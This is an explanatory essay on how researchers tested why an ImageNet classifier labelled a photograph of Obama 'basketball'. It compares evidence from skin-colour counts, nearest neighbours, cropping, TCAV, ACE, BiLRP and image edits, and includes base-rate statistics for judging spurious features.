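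Testing this would require counts for the other classes, which the paper leaves to future work. *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) describes Dulhanty and Wong's audit of people in the 1,000 ImageNet classes, but the audit covered gender and age, not skin colour. They found that males aged 15 to 29 were the largest group. They estimated gender and age with computer vision models, which may have their own biases.

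### Matched photographs and a LIME path

The counts describe a class, so Stock and Cisse also compared individual photographs. They collected pairs from the internet whose main visible difference was the people's skin colour, and ran them through the ResNet. It labelled every photograph with a Black person "basketball" and gave the other photograph in each pair a different label.

This is their strongest evidence. The result would show that the network relied on skin colour if the pairs differed in nothing else, but two photographs from the internet also differ in clothing, lighting, pose and the position of any ball, and the researchers judged for themselves which differences were minor. They do not say how many pairs they tried or whether they left any out, which matters because a few striking pairs are much easier to find than a consistent effect across hundreds.

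The text of Stock and Cisse's paper never mentions Obama. The identification comes from Papernot and McDaniel, who state that they used the same image. The photograph was probably from one of these pairs, which would make its partner important evidence. If the partner showed a white man throwing a similar brown ball in a similar pose, and the network did not label it "basketball", the ball and the pose would not have been enough to produce that label.

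Stock and Cisse's last piece of evidence comes from LIME, a method for estimating which parts of a picture support a prediction. LIME divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of adjoining pixels that look alike. It then makes altered copies of the picture, 1,000 in this study, each with a random selection of patches switched off. The network scores every copy, and LIME fits a weighted sum to the scores, counting copies closer to the original more heavily. The weight of a patch estimates how much it adds to the score for the class.

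Stock and Cisse revealed the patches one at a time, starting with the most important, to produce what they call an explanation path. They used a test image that the network had correctly classified as "basketball", not the Obama photograph. The most important patches show the player's jersey and skin colour.

The path gives little evidence about colour, however, because LIME can only remove or keep a whole patch. When it removes a bare arm, the arm's shape and position disappear along with its colour, so a fall in the score could be due to any of the three. A high weight for the jersey is similarly ambiguous, since the patch includes the lettering, the fabric and the outline of a player's chest.

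### The neighbours with and without the ball

Papernot and McDaniel downloaded a trained ResNet from the repository of the TensorFlow software library, so it may differ from the trained copy Stock and Cisse used. Their model also labelled the photograph "basketball". Searching only the training images in that class, they retrieved the ten whose representations in the last hidden layer were nearest to the photograph's.

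The neighbours showed seven Black and three white basketball players, both men and women. Most matched Obama in skin colour, but Papernot and McDaniel noticed other similarities. The basketballs were close to the football in colour and were in the air, often near the top of the picture. Many players wore white, as Obama did, and held their arms in a similar way. Papernot and McDaniel therefore conjectured that the ball might have been an important factor.

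To test the conjecture, they cropped the football out of the photograph. The prediction changed to "racket". The ten nearest images in that class all showed white tennis players, again both men and women. The background was always green, usually a lawn, and the players wore white and held one hand in the air.

| Photograph | Prediction | People in the ten neighbours | Other similarities that the researchers noted |
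|---|---|---|---|
| With the football | "basketball" | 7 Black and 3 white players | ball's colour and position, white clothing, arm position |
| Football cropped out | "racket" | 10 white players | green background, white clothing, raised hand |

The two rows of neighbours come from different classes, because once the prediction changed, the search could return only images labelled "racket". Obama's skin was the same in both versions of the photograph, so the fall from seven Black players to none followed from the change of class and is not evidence about skin colour.

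The row of tennis players is somewhat relevant to Stock and Cisse's conjecture. If even the images closest to a photograph of a Black man all show white players, the "racket" class may contain few Black people. Skin colour would then help the network to separate "racket" from "basketball", as the conjecture predicts. Alternatively, the class may contain plenty of Black players, but the lawn and the white clothes had more influence on the search results. Counting everyone in the class would take an afternoon and would settle the question.

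The match between the balls has a similar problem. Images labelled "basketball" usually contain a basketball, so finding one in each neighbour is unsurprising. The ball's position high in the air is more informative, provided that most other images in the class show players holding or dribbling it. Similarly, the seven Black players out of ten can't count as evidence until that proportion is compared with the proportion in the rest of the class.

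Papernot and McDaniel conclude that the football's position and appearance contributed to the prediction in addition to Obama's skin colour. They write that their result does not necessarily contradict the earlier finding and offers an alternative, perhaps complementary, explanation. This conclusion is firmer than their figure caption, where they write only that the ball may have been responsible. Their test also does not establish that skin colour contributed, because they changed the ball but not the skin.

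They also suggest using the neighbours to repair a network. Developers could remove ambiguous training images or add new ones that break an unwanted link between a feature, such as skin colour, and a sport. For this photograph, the choice of link would matter a great deal, because adding pictures of Black people playing other sports would do little good if the network had responded mainly to a brown ball in the air.

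### What the crop can and cannot rule out

The crop shows that Obama's skin colour was not sufficient for the label "basketball" in this photograph, because he was still in the picture when the network labelled it "racket". Everything else left in the picture, including his white clothing, his raised arm and the grass, was also insufficient, even in combination with his skin colour.

But skin colour may still have been necessary. Imagine two networks whose score for "basketball" is the sum of separate contributions from the ball, the skin colour and the rest of the photograph, while the score for "racket" is always 7. (Real networks combine features in more complicated ways.)

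| Contribution or score for "basketball" | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Ball | 4 | 4 |
| Skin colour | 3 | 0 |
| Rest of the photograph | 2 | 5 |
| **Score for the original photograph** | 9 | 9 |
| **Score without the ball** | 5 | 5 |
| **Score with only the skin colour changed** | 6 | 9 |

Both networks classify the original photograph as "basketball", by 9 to 7, and both switch to "racket" when the ball is removed. Papernot and McDaniel's result fits both networks equally well, even though only network A uses skin colour. The networks differ only in the last row, which requires a version of the photograph with the skin colour changed and the ball still there.

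The crop does not refute Stock and Cisse, who never claimed that skin colour was sufficient on its own. The results from the crop and from their matched pairs could both be correct, as in network A, where either removing the ball or changing the skin colour changes the label. If the Obama photograph had a well-matched partner with a similar ball and a different label, the two results together would be decent evidence for a network like A.

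The crop doesn't isolate the ball's effect either. Image classifiers usually take a picture of fixed size, 224 by 224 pixels in Stock and Cisse's experiments. A tighter crop enlarges what remains, so Obama and the grass may have filled more of the frame. Cropping also removes the area around the ball, which in a stadium could include seats or spectators. Either change might have made a tennis label more likely. The researchers could have checked this by trimming the same amount from another edge, with the ball still in view, and seeing whether the label stayed the same.

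Papernot and McDaniel also report only the top class for each version of the photograph, so readers can't tell how close the other classes were. If "basketball" scored only slightly higher than "racket" in the original, almost any crop might have reversed their order. If it scored much higher and then dropped far down the list, the ball or its surroundings must have had a large effect. The scores for "basketball", "racket" and "rugby ball" in both versions would have been more informative than the two labels.

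With these reservations, the ball is a better-supported explanation than skin colour for this photograph's label. Papernot and McDaniel altered the picture in a way that removed the ball, and the label changed. Nobody has reported altering Obama's skin colour in it.

### Ping-pong balls and a measure of sensitivity

Stock and Cisse say they concentrated on racial bias because people can spot it easily, and they expected the network to have many other biases. They found that it often labelled street lamps against a blue sky "traffic light", and very often labelled pictures of Asian people dressed in red "ping-pong ball".

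Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, followed up the ping-pong finding with a method called TCAV, short for Testing with Concept Activation Vectors. TCAV estimates how sensitive a class score is to a concept that a person defines with example pictures, such as "striped" for zebras. It works in four steps:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, and some random pictures for comparison.
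2. Run both sets through the network, and train a simple linear classifier to separate their representations in one layer.
3. Take the direction v that points from the random pictures towards the concept, at right angles to the boundary between them.
4. For each image of the class, compute whether its class score would rise if its representation moved slightly in the direction v.

For an image x, the quantity in the last step is S(x) = ∇s · v, where ∇s is the gradient of the class score s with respect to the numbers in the representation. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive. If a small step in the "stripes" direction would raise the "zebra" score for 45 of 50 zebra photographs, the TCAV score for stripes is 0.9.

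Any set of pictures, even a meaningless one, yields a direction v. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. This removed some false results, such as an apparent link between dots and zebras.

Kim et al. applied TCAV to two ImageNet classifiers, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, and tested concepts for colours, textures, objects, gender and race. For "ping-pong ball", their charts compare concepts labelled "latino", "eastasian", "african" and "caucasian". They report that TCAV quantitatively confirms Stock and Cisse's finding that ping-pong balls are highly correlated with a particular race. The race concept gave a stronger signal in layers closer to the prediction, whereas stripes affected "zebra" in earlier layers.

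Part of that increase may come from how TCAV computes its score. In the last hidden layer, the class score is w · h + b, so ∇s is w for every image. S(x) therefore always equals w · v, and each run of TCAV must give a score of exactly 0 or 1. A weak sensitivity gets the same score as a strong one of the same sign.

The reported TCAV result also confirms only part of what Stock and Cisse observed, because it concerns race alone, while they described Asian people dressed in red. A network that linked table tennis to red shirts, or only to Asian people in red shirts, could make the same mistakes. If the concept photographs for one group also differ from the others in background or clothing, v will partly point towards those differences.

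The result makes Stock and Cisse's general claim more plausible, because two other networks trained on ImageNet were sensitive to a race concept in a class named after a ball. But Kim and colleagues report nothing about basketball, though they do list rugby among the classes in which TCAV uncovered a bias. This could matter for the Obama photograph, because an explanation of why the network predicted "basketball" should also explain why it didn't predict "rugby ball".

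### Jerseys

With TCAV, a person must think of a concept before testing it. Someone who suspects skin colour will collect pictures to test skin colour and might never think of sleeves. Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) tried to remove this limitation in *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* with ACE, which finds candidate concepts automatically.

ACE starts with 50 training images of a class and cuts each into patches at three scales, with 15, 50 and 80 patches per image. The small patches tend to capture textures and the large ones whole objects. ACE enlarges each patch to the network's input size, runs it through the network and groups patches whose representations are close together. This is the same idea as a nearest-neighbour search, applied to patches instead of whole images. ACE discards groups that come from only one or a few images and then uses TCAV to score how much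 each remaining group influences the class.

The researchers ran ACE on Inception V3 for 100 randomly selected ImageNet classes. Many results were what a person would expect. For example, the word "Police" on the side of a van mattered for "police van", while the asphalt underneath did not. For "basketball", however, the players' jerseys were the most important concept, ahead of the ball. The researchers inspected 50 training images and found a jersey in 48.

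The network could learn such a rule simply because jerseys appear in 96% of those images, are large, and usually face the camera, whereas the ball is small and often partly hidden by hands. A Black person appears in 53% of the basketball images in Stock and Cisse's count. But as the odds calculation above showed, a feature's frequency in other classes matters too. Players in other ImageNet classes, such as "volleyball" and "soccer ball", also wear jerseys, so the network would need something more specific to separate these sports, perhaps the loose sleeveless cut or the bare arms.

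Ghorbani and colleagues also tested whether a class's important concepts are enough by themselves for the network to predict it. They placed patches from the four most important concepts of a class at random on a blank image, and made 100 such images per class. For 20 of the 100 classes, the network assigned the right class to more than 80% of these collages. They give basketball as an example, and write that jerseys seem to be enough for Inception V3 to predict it. This is closer to a test of reliance than a row of neighbours, because the researchers ran the network on new images they had made. Still, a patch cut around a sleeveless jersey could easily include some neck or shoulder, so the collages don't completely separate clothing from skin.

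The LIME path also ranked the jersey highly, so two research groups using different methods and different networks both pointed to clothing. Papernot and McDaniel's neighbours are consistent with this, since many of the players wore white, as Obama did. Clothing has received less attention than the other features in the photograph, perhaps because a shirt is less striking than a president's skin colour or a ball in mid-air.

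The crop also limits this explanation. White clothing is among the shared features in both rows of neighbours, and Papernot and McDaniel note it as a similarity between the tennis players and the cropped photograph. If Obama's clothing had been enough to produce the label "basketball", cropping the photograph should not have changed the label. At most, the clothing contributed along with the ball or the wider view of the stadium. ACE's ranking also describes the class as a whole, so a jersey can be the most important concept for typical basketball photographs and still contribute little to a prediction about a man who isn't wearing one.

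### Later models

No one appears to have published a test of the Obama photograph on a later image classifier. The test would be quick, because each network would process the photograph only once. Running it on a dozen networks would show whether the error was peculiar to ResNet or common to classifiers trained on ImageNet.

Later classifiers make the same general kind of mistake. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) presents Spurious ImageNet, a collection of photographs covering 100 classes. Each photograph contains a spurious feature of a class but not the object, yet four ImageNet classifiers predicted that class. The examples include a jet of water without a boat for "fireboat", graffiti for "freight car" and a US flag without its pole for "flagpole". A flying ball and a white shirt without a basketball would be a similar example. But the paper's examples involve objects and markings,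 so they don't show how much skin colour matters.

Newer systems that write text about a picture aren't limited to 1,000 classes and can answer "American football", but they may still have learned the association that worried Stock and Cisse. *Uncovering Bias in Large Vision-Language Models at Scale with Counterfactuals* (2024) audits such systems with sets of counterfactual images and lists the words most closely tied to each group of people shown. For some models, the words for images of skinny Black people include "basketball". These words come from descriptions of people, though, and a model could associate Black people with basketball in its writing and still recognise a football correctly.

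A larger test would need many sports photographs, each labelled for several features. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes a set that comes close, which Tong and Kagal assembled in 2020 to study bias in image classification. It has about 800 photographs of basketball and volleyball players, with roughly 200 for each combination of gender and jersey colour. Researchers could use it to measure how much jersey colour affects the predicted sport, but it has no labels for skin colour. Tong and Kagal did label race in a companion set of photographs of doctors and nurses.

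## Reading the neighbours: which shared feature matters

Papernot and McDaniel noticed at least five similarities between the Obama photograph and the nearest photographs of basketball players: skin colour, the colour of the ball, its position in the air, white clothing and the position of the arms. Any of these could have contributed to the label, and some may recur only because they are common in basketball photographs. To narrow the list, a viewer can write out every shared feature, compare how often each one occurs among the neighbours with its base rate (how often it occurs in the whole set of images searched), and find out which parts of the pictures the network matched.

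### List the features before counting them

Someone who suspects skin colour will count that first, find that it matches in seven pictures out of ten, and may stop looking for other shared features. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that neural network research relies too much on intuitions from individual examples, and that this has sometimes led to misleading conclusions. They recommend using an intuition only as the starting point for a hypothesis that evidence could prove wrong.

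It helps to check every row of pictures for the same kinds of feature: objects, their colours and positions, people, clothing, pose, background, lighting, distance from the camera, and marks such as logos and borders. Each feature also needs a definition that another person could apply. "White clothing" might mean a white shirt or any white garment, and "ball in the air" might include a ball in a raised hand. A viewer who chooses these definitions while counting can easily drift towards ones that support what they already suspect.

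One precaution is to shuffle the ten neighbours with 40 random images of the same class and have someone label all 50 without knowing which are which. The labeller then can't favour the neighbours, and the random images give a rough estimate of each feature's base rate in the class. For a feature that occurs in half the class, the standard error is about eight percentage points.

### Count each feature against its base rate

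If a feature has nothing to do with the search, the neighbours should show it about as often as random images from the same class do. For k neighbours and a base rate p, the probability that at least m of them show the feature by chance is

P(X ≥ m) = Σ C(k, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from m to k

where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of k. Researchers commonly treat a probability below 0.05 as a sign that something other than chance is at work.

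Stock and Cisse found at least one Black person in 53% of the basketball training images. At that rate, the probability that seven or more of ten random images would show one is 0.23, so a row like the one for the Obama photograph would turn up nearly one time in four even if skin colour had no influence on the search. The probability is 0.08 for eight or more and 0.02 for nine or more, so it would take at least nine to fall below 0.05.

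The 53% includes every image with a Black person anywhere in it, but Papernot and McDaniel seem to have counted one player per neighbour. The main player may be white in images that show both Black and white people. If the main player is Black in only 45% of the class, the probability falls to 0.10. However, a fairer base rate might leave out images without people, because a photograph of a ball alone is unlikely to be a close neighbour of a photograph of a man. If 12% of the class shows nobody, the rate among the rest is 60% and the probability rises to 0.38. Seven out of ten is weak evidence at any of these base rates.

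Ten pictures are too few for a sensitive test, so the result isn't evidence that skin colour was irrelevant either. If skin colour did influence the search and raised the share of Black players to 78%, the figure for Stock and Cisse's prototypes, a row of ten would include nine or more Black players only 32% of the time. With 75 neighbours, 48 Black players (64%) would be enough for a p-value below 0.05.

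The formula also assumes that the neighbours are independent. Several photographs from one match would share the same players, kit and lighting, so a viewer should count them as one picture.

After Papernot and McDaniel cropped out the football, all ten neighbours showed white tennis players. How striking this is depends on how common such images are in the "racket" class, which they don't report. If 90% of the images in the class show only white players, ten images drawn at random would all do so with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 0.35. If 55% do, the probability is 0.003. It falls below 0.05 only if the share is under about 74%.

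The strength of Stock and Cisse's evidence similarly depends on the number of prototypes, which they don't state. If there were nine, the smallest number that fits their percentages, seven would show a Black person. At a base rate of 53%, the probability of getting seven or more by chance would be 0.12. If there were 50, 39 would show a Black person, and the probability of getting 39 or more by chance would be about 0.0002.

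The contrast with the criticisms adds some evidence even if the numbers were small. With nine prototypes and ten criticisms, the figures would mean that seven prototypes and two criticisms showed a Black person. If the two groups were random samples from the same images, the probability of a split at least this uneven in the same direction would be about 0.02.

### Correct for the number of features

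A long list of features makes it harder to see only what one expects, but it also makes chance findings more likely. If ten independent features have no influence and each has a 5% chance of looking significant, the probability that at least one will look significant is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. With 20 features, it is about 64%.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond. A scan contains thousands of small volumes, and testing each one without correcting for the number of tests will almost certainly produce some false positives. The paper warns that several methods for explaining neural networks likewise produce plausible explanations for networks with random weights.

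The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the cut-off by the number of features counted. With ten features, each needs a probability below 0.005. The number must include every feature that the viewer counted, even those that showed nothing interesting. The table gives the number of neighbours out of ten that must show a feature before chance becomes a poor explanation:

| Base rate | One feature counted | Ten features counted |
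|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 5 |
| 25% | 6 | 7 |
| 53% | 9 | 10 |
| 75% | not possible | not possible |

With 30 features on the list, even ten Black players out of ten would just miss the corrected cut-off.

It's often better to use one row of neighbours to form a suspicion and other rows to test it. For the Obama photograph, someone could collect more pictures that the network wrongly labels "basketball", retrieve the neighbours of each, and record only the position of the ball. The cut-off can then stay at 0.05, because the new pictures test only one feature. Any training image that appears in several rows should count only once.

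### A match with the base rate does not clear a feature

Jerseys, the most important basketball concept in Ghorbani and colleagues' study, appeared in 96% of the images they inspected. At that rate, ten randomly chosen images would all show jerseys with probability 0.66, so finding jerseys in all ten neighbours of a photograph would give no reason to suspect jerseys.

The count misses the jerseys because it compares basketball images only with other basketball images. It can help explain why ten of them were closer to the Obama photograph than the rest, but not what separates basketball from tennis or rugby in the network. When a feature is common throughout a class, it is more useful to compare that class with others. A search of the whole training set does this automatically because its base rates come from all the classes.

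Similarly, if nine in ten training photographs of snowploughs show snow, ten chosen at random would all show it with probability 0.35. Ten snowy neighbours out of ten would therefore be unremarkable, even if the snow caused the mistake. A high base rate may itself be the problem, since it may reflect the collection method rather than where snowploughs usually are.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes a method that separates how often a concept occurs from whether the network relies on it. The method applies to vision transformers, a common type of image classifier. It classifies a concept that often occurs with a class as causal if the network relies on it and as non-discriminative if the network does not. It classifies a concept as spurious if the network relies on it even though the concept rarely occurs with the class in an unbiased setting. To avoid the bias of a single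 dataset, the researchers measured frequency on images from ImageNet and two other collections. Someone reading neighbours can also compute base rates from a second source. If snow appears in 90% of ImageNet's snowplough images but 40% of those in another collection, snow is worth testing regardless of what the neighbours show.

### Count people with labelled photographs

To count images by skin colour, annotators have to judge it from the pictures. They are labelling perceived skin tone, which depends on the lighting and on the annotator, so the same person can receive different labels in different photographs. If one team labels the neighbours and another labels the rest of the class, the counts may differ only because the teams judge skin tone differently.

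Using photographs with existing labels avoids some of this trouble. Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022) proposed a standard test of this kind in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*. Their queries were about 3,000 face images, labelled with the gender each person had stated and a skin tone rated by annotators on a six-point scale. For each query, they retrieved the closest of about 24,000 faces from another collection by cosine similarity and calculated what share of the top 10 and top 50 had the same gender as the query. They split the results by the query person's skin tone. They did not measure the skin tone of the retrieved faces, because that collection had no labels for it.

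In a large network trained on ImageNet's labels, the share of same-gender neighbours differed by 25 percentage points between male and female queries. In a network of the same design, trained without labels on a billion Instagram images, the share was about 95% for men of both skin-tone groups and for lighter-skinned women, and about 10 points lower for darker-skinned women. Women made up about 48% of the searchable faces, so random retrieval would have given close to 50% for every group.

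Goyal and colleagues treat a higher share as an improvement because they want image search to work equally well for all groups. In a search for spurious features, the same 95% would be a warning, because it means gender, or something that goes with it such as hair length, strongly affects which images the network places close together. A classifier built on those representations could easily use gender to predict a sport or an occupation, although we can't tell from the retrieval figures whether it does. The equivalent test for the Obama photograph would need skin-tone labels for the basketball images and many query photographs instead of one.

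### Find the parts that make two images similar

Counting treats a feature as present or absent, and viewers can count only what they notice. Another approach is to calculate how much each part of two images adds to their similarity. *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020) introduces a method for this called BiLRP. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which works backwards through a network to divide an output among the regions of the input image.

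BiLRP explains similarity as measured by the dot product. Suppose that the representations have only two numbers, (2, 1) for the misclassified van and (3, 2) for its nearest snowplough. The dot product is 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8. LRP might trace the van's 2 to the snowy road (1.5) and the white roof (0.5), and its 1 to an orange stripe. For the snowplough, it might trace the 3 to the snowy road and the 2 to an orange blade. BiLRP multiplies the matching shares:

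| Region of the van image | Region of the snowplough image | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Snowy road | Snowy road | 1.5 × 3 = 4.5 |
| White roof | Snowy road | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 |
| Orange stripe | Orange blade | 1 × 2 = 2 |

The contributions add up to 8, and more than half of the similarity comes from the two roads. In general, the contribution of region i in one image and region j in the other is Rᵢⱼ = Σ rᵢₘ r′ⱼₘ, where rᵢₘ is region i's share of the m-th number in the representation and the sum runs over all m. The total equals the similarity exactly in networks that use a common type of layer and add no constants. Cosine similarity divides every contribution by the same two lengths, so the proportions stay the same.

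The method has to work with pairs because a snowy road in one picture adds nothing to the similarity unless something in the other picture activates the same numbers. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey of similar methods for text, makes the same point about sentences. A simpler option is to mark regions in only one image. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) colours the regions that bring an image closer to a reference image or push it further away. In its comparison of a bee with a fly, the wings brought the images closer and the stripes pushed them apart.

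Eberle and colleagues first tested BiLRP on an artificial task with known answers, in which the similarity of two six-digit sequences was the number of matching digits. BiLRP came closer to the correct pairs than three simpler methods. They then applied it to VGG-16, an older image classifier. In one pair of photographs, they expected the network to match two large animals, but most of the similarity came from a small white calf at the side of one picture. In frames from a video of a golfer, part of the similarity came from a small red object in the grass. They note that a person looking at the images would probably have overlooked the red object. A viewer listing shared features could easily have left out the calf too.

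Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used BiLRP to look for spurious features in networks trained without class labels. One of these networks was CLIP, which learns from pictures and their captions. Much of the similarity CLIP computed between two photographs of garbage trucks came from a text logo in the lower left corner of both. Two other networks matched the photographs by the trucks themselves.

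The researchers then inserted a logo into every test image and used CLIP's representations to sort trucks into eight classes. Accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%. It fell only from 83.8% to 83.2% for a network of the same design trained on class labels. When the researchers removed the parts of an early CLIP layer that responded most to text, accuracy on the images with logos recovered to 85.0%. BiLRP had therefore identified a feature that affected predictions.

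Like a heatmap, BiLRP locates a match without showing whether colour, shape or position caused it. It also explains similarity, not the class score, and some of the weights in that score are close to zero. If the first number in the example has almost no weight in the "snowplough" score, the snowy roads make the images similar but have little effect on the label. Anyone with access to the network can check the weights of the numbers that contribute most to the similarity.

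### Name the shared features automatically

A program can also propose the features. In *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) used CLIP, which represents pictures and text in the same space, to name patterns in a classifier's mistakes. For each class, they found the direction in that space that best separated mistakes from correct predictions, then looked for captions whose representations pointed the same way.

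The researchers tested this on 20 groups of objects after removing most of the training images of one type from each group, such as beavers from aquatic mammals. For 80% of the groups, the caption most closely tied to mistakes described that type. But they had written the possible captions themselves, so the method could identify only features that someone had already thought of.

*SPELUNKA* (Parent, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) draws its features from image captions instead of a fixed list. The program writes a caption for every image in a collection, uses a language model to extract the objects, descriptions and settings in each caption, and merges terms with the same meaning. It then takes the images that a model ranks highest for a text query and subtracts each feature's share of the whole collection from its share of those images. This is the base-rate comparison from earlier in the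 section, but with a text query in place of the test image.

For the query "person" in a collection of face photographs, one model ranked some groups much higher than others. Captions mentioning an Asian woman were 18.7 percentage points more common among its top images than in the whole collection, and captions mentioning smiling were 12.3 points more common. Parent and colleagues computed a 95% interval for each feature separately, so a long list could contain some chance findings. They also repeated the comparison on a second collection of faces, which helps guard against this. The difference had the same direction in 14 of 15 cases, although some effects nearly vanished, such as "shirt", which dropped from 6.1 points to 0.4 for one model.

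Parent and colleagues show that errors in captions need not reverse the result. Suppose the captions mention snow for 60% of the images that show it and 5% of those that don't. If 90% of the neighbours and 50% of the class really show snow, the captions will mention it for 54.5% of the neighbours and 32.5% of the class. The measured difference is 22 points instead of 40, but its direction is right. In general, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by the gap between the two caption rates, here 0.60 − 0.05.

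The calculation assumes that the error rates are the same among the top images as elsewhere, which may not hold for the Obama photograph. If its neighbours are mostly close-ups and captions mention clothing more often for close-ups, white shirts will seem over-represented even if they are not. And if the captions never mention where the ball is, the measured difference for its position will always be zero.

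Other methods identify concepts inside the representations. Roberts, Bevandić and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Image Similarity with Automatically Extracted Concept Activation Vectors*, train a second, small network to rewrite each representation as a weighted sum of directions, which they call concepts. To measure how much a concept matters to the similarity of two images, they remove it from one image's representation at a time and add the two resulting drops in similarity. For a row of neighbours, they can average the result over all the pairs that include the test image. The concepts have no names, so a viewer has to work out what each one represents from the image crops that activate it most strongly. Viewers may therefore still see what they expect, though on a smaller scale.

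Starting from a name doesn't remove this risk. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) studied classifiers that detect a named concept, such as "horse", from the representations in a ResNet. For each of 148 concepts, they trained one detector in the usual way and collected its false positives, which were images it accepted even though they didn't contain the concept. They then trained a second detector to recognise these false positives, without using any images of the concept. The second detectors still identified the original concepts with 74% accuracy on average, compared with 81% for the usual detectors and 50% for guessing.

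Much of the usual detectors' accuracy therefore seems to come from things that accompany the concept. A detector for "snow" might respond partly to grey light or bare trees, and its name would make this easier to overlook. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues warn that people rarely question a concept they have chosen themselves. They cite earlier advice to inspect images across the whole range of a detector's responses, since the most extreme examples can be misleading about what it detects.

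## Testing a suspected feature by changing the image

The training images of basketball players closest to the Obama photograph show a ball high in the air, but images like that also tend to show raised arms and upturned faces. Testing whether the network relies on the ball requires changing only the ball.

Work on text classifiers shows why this step matters. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, looked for superficial patterns in sentence pairs that go with a particular label. In their data, for example, the odds of the label "contradiction" are 2.86 times as high when the word "never" appears. They edited the sentences to remove each pattern without changing how the two sentences relate, then measured whether the classifier gave the label a lower probability. One network, BERT, relied on nine of ten patterns, while another, RoBERTa, relied on six. Both were trained on the same sentences,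 so the training data alone could not have shown this difference.

It's best to record the class scores as well as the label. The softmax converts scores to probabilities so that log(p₁ / p₂) = s₁ − s₂ for any two classes. If an edit lowers the score for "basketball" by 1 relative to "rugby ball", the odds of "basketball" against "rugby ball" fall by a factor of about 2.7, even if the label stays the same.

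### Cropping, masking and filling in

Cropping is the crudest edit because, as in Papernot and McDaniel's test, it removes the surroundings and can enlarge what remains. Masking covers the ball with a plain patch and leaves everything else in place. But few training photographs may have had a grey rectangle in the sky, so the rectangle itself may change the network's prediction. Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, call this problem missingness bias. A patch cut exactly to the ball's outline also leaves a round shape, which may still look like a ball.

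To check for these effects, a researcher can cover the feature with a loose rectangle, try several fill colours, and cover patches of the same size elsewhere. If covering the ball lowers the "basketball" score by 4 points, and covering equal patches of grass or seating lowers it by 1 point on average, about 3 points of the drop are due to the ball.

A researcher can leave out part of an image altogether with a vision transformer, because this type of network divides the image into squares and can process any subset of them. Kang and colleagues tested a version that uses 196 squares. They removed one square at a time and measured how far the network's confidence in the correct class fell. They then divided the largest fall caused by removing a square outside the labelled object's box by the largest fall caused by removing one inside it. A ratio above 1 means that the most influential square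 lies outside the box.

In a network trained on labels in the usual way, the ratio averaged 1.76 for correctly classified basketball photographs, one of the ten highest averages among ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For rugby balls it averaged 1.87. Kang and colleagues noticed that in sports classes the networks tended to focus on the person, which fits the earlier finding that jerseys matter more than the ball. As with LIME's patches, removing a square can't separate the effects of skin, clothing and shape. The method can also underestimate the importance of large features, because removing one square of a jersey that fills thirty leaves most of the jersey in view.

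Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025), in *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, used masking to study how CLIP sorts photographs of people into indoor and outdoor scenes. When they blacked out the person, accuracy rose for indoor scenes and fell for outdoor ones. They suggest that CLIP may use the presence of a person as a sign of an outdoor scene, especially for people of African ancestry. But the same pattern would appear if the large black shape itself made CLIP favour "indoor". The researchers also prepared versions with the person blurred, and if these gave the same result, the black shape would be a less likely explanation.

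Inpainting uses a generative model to fill the covered area with new background. Xiang and colleagues used it to remove bystanders and number plates from about 10% of their photographs. They instructed the model to draw a scene without people and checked the results by hand. Programs for four tasks, including finding faces and estimating poses, performed about as well on the altered photographs as on the originals. This is encouraging, but if the covered object is a ball and the photograph still shows a man in a throwing pose, the model may well draw another ball. A useful control is to inpaint a patch of plain grass in the same photograph, which should leave the scores almost unchanged.

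### Matched pairs of real photographs

Real photographs have no editing artefacts, but any two differ in many ways. The pairs that Stock and Cisse chose because skin colour was the "primary apparent difference" also differ in many other ways.

Comparisons of real photographs can give opposite answers in different collections. Xiang and colleagues ran programs that locate people on their own collection, FHIBE, and an earlier one, FACET. The programs were more accurate for people with darker skin in FHIBE and for people with lighter skin in FACET. Accuracy also varied with body pose, hugging, the proportions of the picture and how much of the body was visible. When the researchers looked only at photographs with most of the body in view, one of the programs showed no significant difference in accuracy by skin tone.

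Someone who collects pairs should therefore write down the matching rules before running the network, and keep every pair that meets them. For the Obama photograph, the rules would cover the features its neighbours shared, such as the ball's colour and position, the clothing and the arms.

The simplest analysis uses the pairs in which only one photograph gets the label "basketball". If skin colour and everything that goes with it had no influence, that photograph would show the darker-skinned person half the time. It would show the darker-skinned person in all of three pairs by chance one time in eight, in all of five pairs one time in 32, and in all of ten pairs about one time in a thousand.

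Even a long run doesn't isolate skin colour if the pairs also differ consistently in some other way. Someone who doesn't know the predictions can check for this by listing every visible difference in each pair. A researcher could also stage the photographs by having several people wear the same shirt and throw the same ball from the same spot, then repeat the throw with an empty hand, though their faces, hair and build would still differ.

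### Generated edits

An image editor that follows written instructions can remove the ball from a photograph or change the person's skin colour. The results look natural, so unrequested changes are easy to miss. *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing* (2026) reports that several such editors lightened the person's skin in 62–71% of their outputs. The rate was 72–75% for portraits of Indian and Black people, 54% for East Asian people and 44% for white people. An editor told to take the ball out of Obama's hand could therefore lighten his face too, and the change in the "basketball" score would reflect both edits.

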